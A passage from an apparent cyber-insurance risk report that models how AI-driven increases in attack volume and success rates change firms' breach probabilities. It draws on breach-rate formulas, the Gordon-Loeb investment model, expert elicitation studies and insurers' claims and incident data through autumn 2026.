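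If all attempts, skilled ones included, become fifty times as common and succeed as often as before, an average rate of 0.02 rises to 1.0. At that rate, 63% of identical firms would have a breach, compared with 42% of firms in the uneven group. Both groups have the same total number of breaches, so victims in the uneven group average 2.4 breaches each, against 1.6 among the identical firms.

This calculation multiplies every firm's breach rate by the same number, which is reasonable if the safer firms are safer because of good defences. But some may have low rates only because few attackers have targeted them. For example, two firms might each have a breach rate of 0.002 a year. The first gets 1,000 attempts a year, each with a two-in-a-million chance of success. The second gets 10, each with a 200-in-a-million chance. If new attackers make 1,000 more attempts a year on each firm, the first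 firm's rate doubles to 0.004, while the second's rises about a hundredfold to 0.202.

For a firm that attackers used to ignore, it is better to multiply the number of new attempts by the rate at which attacks on that firm succeed, and add the result to the old breach rate, than to multiply the old breach rate. This holds even though the success rate may be little more than a guess. An analyst who knew only that total attempts had tripled would multiply both breach rates by three, giving 0.006 each, and would miss nearly all of the new breaches.

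### What happens when firms can spend more on defence

So far the firm's defences have stayed as they were. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model of how much a firm should spend to improve them. It covers one set of information over one period. The threat probability t is the chance that someone attempts a breach, and the vulnerability v is the chance that the attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. L is t multiplied by the money lost in a breach, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. (Gordon and Loeb write λ for the money lost, but here λ is always the breach rate.)

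Spending an amount z lowers the success chance from v to S(z, v), the breach function. Each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before, and no finite amount makes the information perfectly safe. The firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

so it keeps spending until the last dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of breach function:

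S₁ = v / (αz + 1)^β

S₂ = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is, with α above 0 and β at least 1.

For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For the second family, the best spending as a share of vL is ln(x)/x, where x = αvL × ln(1/v). This share is largest at x = e, where it equals 1/e. For the first family, the largest possible share is 25% when β = 1, and it rises towards 1/e as β grows.

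The 37% limit, a popular rule of thumb, doesn't hold for every breach function. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises that to nearly 100%. Later work showed that the 37% limit does hold whenever the logarithm of the breach function is convex in spending.

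Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed while the firm chooses its security spending, but their formulas also give the effect of a higher t. The table uses their illustrative α of 0.00001, with β = 1, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a loss of $2 million per breach. It gives the yearly chance of a breach, with the best extra security spending in brackets.

| | Threat probability 0.2 | Threat probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
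| No extra spending | 10% | 20% |
| First breach function | 7.1% ($41,000) | 10.0% ($100,000) |
| Second breach function | 7.2% ($47,000) | 7.2% ($147,000) |

With the first function, the breach probability of a firm that spends optimally rises with the square root of the threat. With the second, it doesn't rise at all, but each doubling of the threat adds $100,000 to the firm's security spending. The two functions give almost the same result at the lower threat. Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in either family matches real defences. If a firm doesn't adjust its spending, which may be more realistic in the first year of a surge, doubling the threat doubles its breach probability under either function.

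The model fits a large rise in low-skill attacks poorly for several reasons. The most obvious is that t is a probability, so a threat of 0.2 can't become ten times as large. Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat for simplicity. In a footnote, they worked out a case with two threats, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and a vulnerability of 0.1, and found a 16.28% chance of loss, slightly below the 17% from simple addition. The chance of loss is below the sum for the same reason that 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ rises more slowly as n grows.

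The fix is to replace t with an expected number of attempts, which can be any size, and let v be the success rate of each attempt. Callegaro and colleagues do this, but the method is easy to misapply. They assume about 60 attacks a year, in line with a survey by the insurer Hiscox, and a vulnerability consistent with earlier work on synthetic data. At $10,000 per breach, their expected loss of about $390,000 a year implies 39 breaches a year, while the example firm expects one in fifty years. An analyst who takes the number of attempts from one source needs a success rate for the same kind of attempt.

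The model also leaves out attackers' reactions, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledged. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race between an attacker looking for a software flaw and a defender trying to find and fix it. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate passes a threshold, which is inversely proportional to the cost of attacking. A defender exactly at the threshold has no chance of being compromised. If the cost of attacking then falls to a quarter, the chance jumps to 50%, which can't happen in a model with a fixed threat.

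Finally, AI may change the breach function itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) separates two effects of attackers' spending on AI: it makes attacks stronger against everyone, and it erodes the benefit of defences firms have already bought. The second effect is larger for firms that have invested more, since they have more of that benefit to lose. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, t rises and α falls, so a firm that spends more in response gets less for its money than the table suggests.

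### Attacks that never come because they don't pay

All of these formulas need a value for n, and for many possible attacks it is close to zero. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They cite a survey in which 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and note that far fewer than 20% of people become victims.

Their answer is that criminals who attack in bulk need a profit on average. An attack is worth running only if

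(1 − s) × (sum over all targets of success chance × gain) > cost of attacking all of them

where s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. It isn't enough that some of the targets would be profitable, because the attacker can't tell which ones they are without paying to try.

Suppose a bank account holds $100 and its owner uses their dog's name as the password. Florêncio and Herley assume that 1% of customers do this, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. One account in a million is then open to the attack. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and share the money, so each can expect $1 for every million customers attacked. Other customers' better passwords protect the dog owner by making the attack not worth the effort.

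*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) applies similar reasoning to choosing targets. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker must succeed once in every 20 tries to break even. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among targets worth attacking than among the rest. Few signs are that informative, so most targets worth attacking escape attack.

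When AI makes each attempt cheaper, more firms become worth attacking, including some that attackers had previously ignored. In Herley's example, an attacker whose costs fall to a tenth needs only one success in 200 tries, and a sign that is 50 times more common is enough. *Network Reciprocity* gives a compact version of the same condition.

In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks become unprofitable once defenders block more than 1 − c/b of attempts, where c is the cost of an attempt and b is the gain from a success. If a success gains the attacker $10,000, defenders must block more than 99.9% of attempts that cost $10 each, or more than 99.999% of attempts that cost 10 cents each.

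Some attack costs have already fallen a long way. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) used about $0.70 of AI per run at the prices of the time. If one run in 10,000 led to a payment, the AI would cost $7,000 per payment. That is far less than the average ransom of more than $2 million that the paper reports for 2025, when gangs preferred prominent victims, but it could be more than a small shop would pay. As AI prices fall, smaller victims become worth attacking.

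*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. Cheap AI labour makes the less popular ones worth attacking. The researchers also tested whether AI could pick out valuable information from half a million emails. It found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The extra spending paid off only if a password was worth more than about $0.40, so some attacks were still only marginally profitable in 2025.

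Cheaper attempts don't make every attack profitable. The dog's-name fraud still brings in only $1 per million customers, so it is profitable only if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer. AI would help attackers more by improving the odds. If it could find the dog's name for 10% of people and the username for 10%, instead of 1% for each, the expected return would rise a hundredfold. But more attackers would have to share the returns, and cashing out remains difficult. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need people to pass the money on, and each of those helpers is useful only once or twice.

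The evidence so far fits this argument reasonably well. The attacker AWS described got into hundreds of poorly protected devices and moved on from well-defended networks, as someone looking for easy successes would. Hughes and colleagues found little change in the wider cybercrime business, which suggests that for many frauds the cost of an attempt wasn't the main obstacle. But Florêncio and Herley's model covers criminals who attack ordinary consumers in bulk and excludes anyone who picks a particular victim. Companies hold more money, and AI can now tailor an attack to each of them cheaply, so the protection the model describes is probably weaker for a company than for a consumer.

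The main consequence for the volume model is that n can jump. A type of attack that wasn't profitable last year has no baseline to multiply, and a fall in costs can lead attackers to use it against thousands of firms at once. An analyst has to add such attacks as a new term in λ.

### Which form to choose

The table shows the example firm's breach probability under five assumptions. In each case, only low-skill attempts rise. The uneven group has the same average breach rate as the example firm and a shape parameter of 0.5.

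| Assumption | 5 times the attempts | 50 times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability simply equals λ | 8.0% | 75.5% |
| Independent attempts, 1 − e^(−λ) | 7.7% | 53.0% |
| Average over an uneven group of firms | 7.2% | 36.9% |
| Added attempts succeed a quarter as often | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| Added attempts are copies that the firm already blocks | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At five times the attempts, the first three rows are within a percentage point of each other, so the shape of the curve hardly matters. A lower success rate for the added attempts, however, can cut the breach probability by more than half. A risk manager should therefore use 1 − e^(−λ) with the formula for λ that includes r, and put most of the effort into estimating r. The simple proportional form is also fine while λ is below about 0.1, where it overstates the probability by at most about 5%.

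If attempts rise fiftyfold, the choice of curve also affects the breach probability. An insurer should use the negative binomial form to estimate how many policyholders will have at least one breach, and keep using λ for the total number of breaches.

Each wrong choice produces a different error in the results. The proportional form gives probabilities above 100% once attempts rise far enough. Treating firms as identical gets the total number of breaches right but predicts too many victims and too few repeat victims, which an insurer can check against its own claims. If r is too high, breaches rise steadily with attempts but more slowly than forecast. If the added attempts are mostly copies, breaches level off while attempts keep rising. If new attackers target firms that others ignored, the extra breaches occur mainly at firms with no past breaches, where a multiplier predicts almost none.

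## Estimating the AI multiplier with expert judgement

The formula for λ needs two numbers for the effect of AI, the volume multiplier m and the success rate r of the added attempts relative to the old ones. Past losses are little help in estimating either. Claims from 2025 reflect the tools that attackers had in 2025 or earlier, and some are still coming in. Incident reports rarely record whether the attacker used AI, and the victim may have no way to know. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that little data links real harm directly to AI. Few published models explain how AI's hacking skills would turn into harm, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI.

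Modellers in this position ask experts, as the nuclear industry has long done for accidents that are too rare to count. In this practice, called expert elicitation, each expert answers the same narrow questions, gives a range as well as a best guess, and explains their reasoning. SaferAI's December 2025 study attempts this in detail for AI and cybercrime.

### Nine scenarios, each a chain of steps

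Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They gave attackers OC grades, which reflect the skill, time and money behind an operation. An OC1 attacker is an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 means one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 means about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million and several months. OC4 covers leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers the most capable states.

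The OC1 attacker in the study uses phishing to divert invoice payments. OC2 attackers steal data with bought passwords, or use phishing to steal passwords for resale. OC3 gangs knock websites offline, or use ransomware against small or large companies. In the remaining scenarios, OC4 attackers sabotage a small or a large power utility, and OC5 attackers steal defence secrets.

Every scenario multiplies the same four factors as the $102 million ransomware calculation earlier: attackers, attempts, success rate and damage.

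To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by their purpose. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, a gang without AI has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its software, then a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges, and so on through nine steps. Multiplying all nine chances gives the 6.4% success rate mentioned earlier. Multiplying is valid even though the steps depend on one another, because each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. However, the method treats every step as pass or fail.

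### Tying the estimates to test scores

The researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, which they measured with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers typically asked for the chance of completing one step of the attack with an AI that could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty. Because the answers apply to a level of ability rather than a particular product, a modeller can use a new AI system's scores to find the relevant estimates.

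The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each gave 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. They then discussed their differences in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and estimated again. The exercise covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

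For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the panel. They prompted it to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers turned each estimate and its range into a probability distribution. The computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Using the same expert for every factor in a run keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

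The simulation matters because multiplying the most likely values for each step can give a misleading answer. For small-firm ransomware with the AI of October 2025, those values, including the one for the victim's decision to pay, multiply to a success rate of 3.7%, but the most likely result in the simulation is 1.6%.

### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

The researchers use "uplift" for the increase that AI causes, and they define

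volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)

The volume multiplier m is measured from a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. Efficacy uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Target uplift, which has no formula, is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims than before.

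With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It was higher still with AI that could solve every benchmark task ("saturation"). At both levels of AI ability, attack volume rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the data theft scenario, the AI of October 2025 did not raise the success rate.

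Expected damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage. The explanation from the model standing in for the experts was that AI tools might slow down or mislead people who were already competent. But part of the fall comes from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Trimming the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so I would not count either fall as evidence that AI makes attackers less effective.

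No single factor dominated overall, but attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, because the simulated experts expected busier attackers to run short of infrastructure and attract police attention. For a volume model, this suggests that extra attacks would come from new attackers rather than from existing ones making more attempts, which is a reason to expect r to be below 1.

The model-generated increases in the ransomware scenario for small firms are modest. The table gives the scenario's most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

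| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| All attempts, as a multiple of the baseline | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Chance that an attempt ends in a payment | 1.9% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |

The multiples in the third row come from the most likely values. Murray and colleagues calculate uplift from averages, which are higher because the ranges have long upper ends. This choice can change the direction of an effect. The most likely success rate in October 2025 is below the baseline, but it is above the baseline by their average-based measure.

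The evidence for target uplift was weak. AI increased the number of ransomware gangs attacking small firms, but barely increased the number attacking large ones. For power utilities, however, the number of attackers rose more for large targets. A small company therefore shouldn't expect AI to draw ransomware gangs away to bigger victims.

### How far to trust the estimates

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. But the disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is a problem for a volume model, which is made up of these quantities.

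The workshop discussion suggests some reasons for the experts' disagreement, which a benchmark score can't resolve. Some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade is gaining the trust of an established operation, rather than skill, and that AI doesn't remove it. LockBit, the most active operation in 2022, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that is already public, or existing gangs to start targeting small firms. AI could also help each gang make more attempts by taking over the slowest technical work, but a gang that attacks more often is easier to notice.

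Some answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. One such person has a lot of influence in a panel of nine. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a similar exercise, recruited 46 subject experts and 22 general forecasters.

On the scenario that humans also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In places, the human panel estimated an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the model's. The gap widened for more capable AI, so the two disagree most on the estimates most relevant to a future surge. Nobody knows which is right, because there is no record of the true number of gangs.

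*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more encouraging about using models as experts. Its panels of language models gave estimates of AI cyber risk close to those of human panels, and the model panels' answers had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results. But correlation doesn't detect a constant bias, so a panel whose every answer was 30% of the true figure would still score 1. The SaferAI comparison suggests that models have this kind of bias when they estimate quantities.

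A commenter on SaferAI's post suggested instead showing experts the AI system and asking them directly how much damage to expect. Attacks may multiply once they become very profitable, and defenders spend more once losses mount. An expert can allow for both effects, which a fixed product of four factors leaves out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single figure for total damage would hide where the risk comes from. The commenter countered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and the method only hides that disagreement.

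SaferAI accepted that holding everything static, including defences, is probably the biggest drawback of its approach. Its models also treat the factors as independent and have not yet been compared with incident data. For volume, the reader's point about profit is hard to dismiss, because a fall in costs can suddenly make a whole class of victims worth attacking. A modeller can ask both kinds of question and investigate large differences between the answers, as SaferAI says it would like to do.

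Experiments can replace some of the guesswork. A human uplift study compares people who work with AI to people who work without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) applies this method to hacking. Such studies can measure success and speed, which can inform r and the number of attempts per attacker, but they can't show how many more people would take up crime.

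### October 2025 is already out of date

In the study, "state of the art" meant solving about 55% of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, and 12.5% of BountyBench. The BountyBench figure came from an older OpenAI model because newer results weren't on the public leaderboard. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made their estimates too low even at the time. The older score matters because the human experts' risk estimates depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores.

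Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give an idea of how much models have improved since. One measure is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by a wide margin.

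The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, summarised AISI's results in July 2026. AISI tests models on 95 puzzles of the same general type as Cybench's. BIS reported that Mythos solved 68.6% of the hardest tier and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. Both models also took over an entire simulated network in some attempts. Newer models have come out since.

These scores don't convert exactly into Cybench or BountyBench scores, but the saturation column is now a better guide to what AI can do than the October 2025 column, at least for Cybench-style puzzles. This is less certain for BountyBench, because the version the researchers used requires a model to find flaws in real software. Using the saturation column instead of the October 2025 column raises the volume uplift for small-firm ransomware from 1.3 to 2.2.

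The study assumes that every attacker makes full use of the AI and faces no restrictions. In practice, attackers will lag behind what AI can do, because some gangs will adopt it slowly and safeguards will stop some requests.

### A low, middle and high multiplier

The ransomware estimates can illustrate how to derive values of m from a study like this. They are a reasonable stand-in for low-skill attacks because the gangs in that scenario rent their malware and exploit known flaws in exposed systems, which takes little skill, although the gangs themselves are skilled. The estimates are probably somewhat low, since volume uplift was larger for amateur phishing.

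First, the multiplier must be measured from 2025, because the example firm's baseline is from that year. If the uplift was 1.3 in 2025 and is 2.2 at saturation, the multiplier from 2025 is 2.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.7. If attackers in 2025 were not yet using AI fully, the true multiplier lies between 1.7 and 2.2. This gives a low case of about 2.

The multiplier also needs correcting for the gap between the language model's estimates and the humans'. If the model's figures for gangs and for attempts at saturation are each 45% too low, the multiplier is 1.7 ÷ 0.55², or about 5.7. If each is 70% too low, it is 1.7 ÷ 0.3², or about 19. These corrected figures lean high because they adjust only the saturation estimates, and the gap already existed in October 2025, though it widens as AI improves. Rounding 1.7, 5.7 and 19 to 2, 5 and 20 gives usable low, middle and high cases, and more precision would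 be pointless.

The next table gives the example firm's yearly breach probability in each case, for three values of r.

| Volume multiplier | Added attempts succeed a quarter as often | Equally often | Twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 2 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Middle: 5 | 3.4% | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| High: 20 | 8.7% | 26.3% | 44.6% |

A low multiplier with effective new attempts is worse for the firm than a middle one with clumsy attempts. Reporting only a range for the multiplier, m, therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

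These estimates apply once attackers have fully adopted the AI. For the coming year, a modeller can apply part of the increase. If half of it occurs within the year, the middle multiplier falls from 5 to 3, and the breach probability at equal success rates is 4.9%.

An insurer also needs an average across the cases, because the expected number of breaches rises in proportion to m. If it gives the middle case a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the average multiplier is 8, well above the middle case, and most of it comes from the high case. An insurer that budgets for the middle case will therefore collect too little on average. The commercial catastrophe model described in CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* makes a similar distinction, with a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier to launch.

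A company or insurer that can afford its own panel should ask for the multiplier directly. The wide ranges in the ransomware table mix two kinds of uncertainty: how many gangs there are, and how much AI changes that number. An expert who believes there are 25 gangs without AI and 30 with it implies a multiplier of 1.2, even if both counts are wrong. Asking each expert for "attempts next year divided by attempts in 2025" removes the first kind of uncertainty, which doesn't matter for the multiplier. If the answers fall into two groups, say around 1.5 and around 15, keeping two cases is better than averaging them into a figure no expert believes.

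### Counting each effect once

AI can increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, and it is easy to count the same improvement twice. In the ransomware scenario at saturation, attempts rise 2.2 times and the success rate rises about 2.3 times, so successful attacks rise about fivefold. An analyst who hears "five times as many attacks", uses that figure as m, and then multiplies the success rate by 2.3 will estimate nearly twelve times as many breaches. Analysts therefore need to know whether a multiplier counts attempts or successes before using it.

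The formula with r assumes that AI leaves the old attempts as they were. If AI also helps existing attackers, it is simpler to use one average for everyone:

λ = 0.005 + 0.015 × m × e

Here e is the success rate of all low-skill attempts after AI divided by the rate before AI. An analyst should use either r or e, but not both.

Some improvements could go under either heading, so the modeller has to choose one in advance. Better research on victims, for example, might let a gang attack more firms or make each attack more likely to work. Murray and colleagues often set the chance of completing the research stage at 100% and account for its quality in the later steps. If poor research would prevent an attack from starting, they count that as fewer attempts.

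Evidence from vendors needs the same sorting. The law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites simulated phishing tests by the company Hoxhunt. AI-written emails tailored to their recipients were 31% less effective than those of human security testers in 2023, and 24% more effective by March 2025. These tests measure only success rates, and they compare AI with professionals. For a fraudster who already wrote as well as those professionals, the 2025 result suggests an r of about 1.24. Someone who used to send clumsy mass emails might gain much more.

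A rise in recorded breaches reflects changes in both the number of attacks and their success rate, so it should be compared with m × e. An analyst who uses it as an estimate of m has to leave e at 1 to avoid counting the change in success twice.

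## Checking the estimate against claims and incident counts

In the expert-based cases, the example firm's breach probability ranges from 2.3% to 44.6%. Claims and incident counts can narrow that range. If low-skill attempts had already risen fivefold and succeeded as often as before, an insurer covering a thousand such firms would see breaches rise from 20 a year to about 80.

Insurers almost never see failed attempts, so their records can test only the product m × e.

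### Making a fair comparison

The number of claims can rise because risk rose or because insurers sold more policies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, collects data on both claims and policies. American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). But the number of policies rose 33%, to 5.84 million, so claims per 100 policies fell by a tenth, from about 1.07 to 0.96.

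The fall is also misleading, because most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another business policy. Endorsements rose by 53.8% and primary cyber policies by only 13.6%. If endorsements produced no claims, the claim rate per primary policy would have risen by about 6%. The true change in risk probably lies between that 6% rise and the 10% fall, well below 20%.

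Two other things distort the US totals. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) explains that the insurer Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to the US in 2025, which added policies, and presumably claims, that had existed elsewhere the year before. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* counts third-party claims together with first-party ones, so a wave of lawsuits raises the total even if attacks stay level.

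Claims also vary with the time of year. *UK Cyber Claims 2025* reports that Marsh's British clients made a record 668 notifications in 2025, and that the third and fourth quarters were the busiest. An analyst should therefore compare October with the previous October where possible, though the earlier year may itself have been unusual. Marsh's *Europe Cyber Claims Report 2025* attributes a fall in notifications in 2025 partly to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world.

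Late reporting matters most for the newest months. Suppose an insurer knew of only 60 claims from October 2025 by early December 2025, but the total eventually reached 100. If it knows of 72 claims from October 2026 by early December 2026, claims are up 20%. Comparing 72 with the final 100 would wrongly show a fall of 28%.

The opposite mistake is possible if victims now notice attacks sooner. In *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026), Max Henderson, who runs incident response at the consultancy Kroll, describes attacks by AI agents as loud, touching every system at once. If the insurer now hears of 72% of October's claims by early December instead of 60%, faster reporting explains the whole 20% rise. Coalition measures claims at six months of age, so it won't have a comparable figure for October 2026 until spring 2027.

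### Claims up to the middle of 2026

Coalition's overall claim frequency stayed roughly level from 2022 to 2025, Woods reports, but the types of claim moved in different directions. According to Risk & Insurance, claims for business email compromise, where an attacker gets into a company's mailbox, rose 15% in 2025 to 0.47 per 100 policies, while claims for fraudulent transfers fell 18% to 0.42 and ransomware claims were flat.

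Working backwards, email compromise and transfer fraud together went from about 0.92 claims per 100 policies in 2024 to 0.89 in 2025, a slight fall, even though email compromise alone rose by 15%. Part of the explanation may be that Coalition files each claim under one type. When a company or its bank stops a transfer in time, the claim can stay under email compromise instead of becoming transfer fraud. Chance also plays a part, because a few hundred claims of one type can vary by about 13% from one year to the next with no change in risk. The 15% rise is therefore only just large enough to take seriously.

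The signal is stronger in late 2025. Woods reports that email compromise claims rose 30% in that period and continued to rise into 2026. The 30% figure comes from Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which draws on more than 110,000 policyholders.

Resilience, whose clients average about $2 billion in revenue, had a similar split. Multiplying its claim frequency by each type's share of claims gives the rates per 100 policies:

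| Resilience's claims per 100 policies | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| Phishing and other social engineering | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Fraudulent transfers | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Lawsuits over data collection | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Claims with a loss so far | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Total claims rose by 36%, and lawsuits over practices such as website tracking account for about five of the twelve extra claims. Social engineering claims rose by 24%. Claims with a loss fell, but many claims from early 2026 were only weeks or months old when Resilience published the figures in August, and some will still lead to a loss.

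The change in claims also depended on company size. Among Chubb's American customers, claims per 100 policies in 2025 rose from 1.21 to 1.39 for small firms and fell from 15.16 to 9.95 for the largest. Among its small European customers, the rate rose from 0.85 to 1.58. A rise in low-skill attacks would produce this pattern, since such attacks hit whoever is easy to reach, but the figures don't prove that this was the cause. The European rate had also been 1.58 in 2020, and the rate for small firms in Australia and New Zealand barely moved.

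Figures from before 2026 show no rise in severe breaches. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that large-loss claims fell by about 30% in the first half of 2025.

None of this resembles a fivefold increase, but these claims mostly predate the surge.

### The surge in the autumn of 2026

Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, 2.2 times the 48 they reported in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal. If incidents were independent of one another, counts this small would be consistent with an underlying ratio between about 1.6 and 3.1. They probably weren't independent, so the range should be wider. On 21 October several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. A scare like that can prompt many companies to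 report in the same week.

Comparing against May also inflates the ratio if autumn is usually busier. If autumn is normally 20% busier than spring, which is a guess, the ratio falls to 1.8. But Marsh probably gained few clients in five months, so growth in its business explains little of the rise.

Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms about October. Most reported large increases, and many put them between 30% and 100%. Details in Claims Journal show that the firms didn't all count the same thing.

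| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Not stated | 5 times |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | 3 times |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | 3 times |
| Cisco | Incidents | Its 2026 average | More than 2 times |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | +72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or similar | About +67% |
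| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | +60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | +41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | +27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

The largest increases are mostly in calls and requests for help. Sygnia and others were turning victims away, and a company that one firm rejects will call another, so a single breach can produce several requests. Incident counts are more reliable, and among the ten firms that compared incidents or attacks with October 2025 or a similar period, the median increase is about 60%.

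Every figure in the table is a count, and converting it to a rate requires the firm's number of customers, which Reuters' article doesn't give. If a firm had 60% more incidents and 15% more customers, its incidents per customer rose by 39%. Customer growth could explain the whole increase only if the firm had 60% more customers, and most of these firms probably didn't grow that fast. Sophos's incident count didn't rise, but its billable hours went up by 23%, so a flat count can also hide a change.

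### Do the extra intrusions become severe breaches?

Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were rising sharply while the number of severe incidents stayed level. If that holds generally, it is wrong to multiply the chance of every kind of breach by the same number. Rapid7 gave no split between severe and lower-level incidents, but if one in ten was severe a year ago, a 41% rise in the total with no change in severe incidents would mean that lower-level ones rose by 46%.

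Several reasons are possible, and they lead to different forecasts. The new intruders may get in easily but fail to go further, like the attacker AWS described. In that case, severe breaches stay level until the tools improve.

The severe breaches may also not have happened yet. Resilience cites a Verizon finding that 73% of ransomware victims had been infected with password-stealing software, or had login details leaked, in the year before the attack. For half of those victims, this happened within 95 days of the attack. Intrusions from October could therefore still lead to ransomware in early 2027.

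Or the criminals may be short of staff. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang and was told that the gang was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some of the work of extortion still needs people, a limit that automating the work would remove.

Finally, Rapid7 sells monitoring, which can stop an intrusion before it becomes severe. Companies without any monitoring may be doing worse than its customers.

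Other counts do show more serious attacks. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found 38% more ransomware incidents in the third quarter than in the second. The share that began with attackers exploiting an internet-facing service doubled, from 14% to 28% of the cases where investigators could tell. Together these figures imply that ransomware through exposed services rose about 2.8 times in one quarter, while ransomware by every other route rose about 16%. (This assumes that the cases with a known starting point are typical of the rest.)

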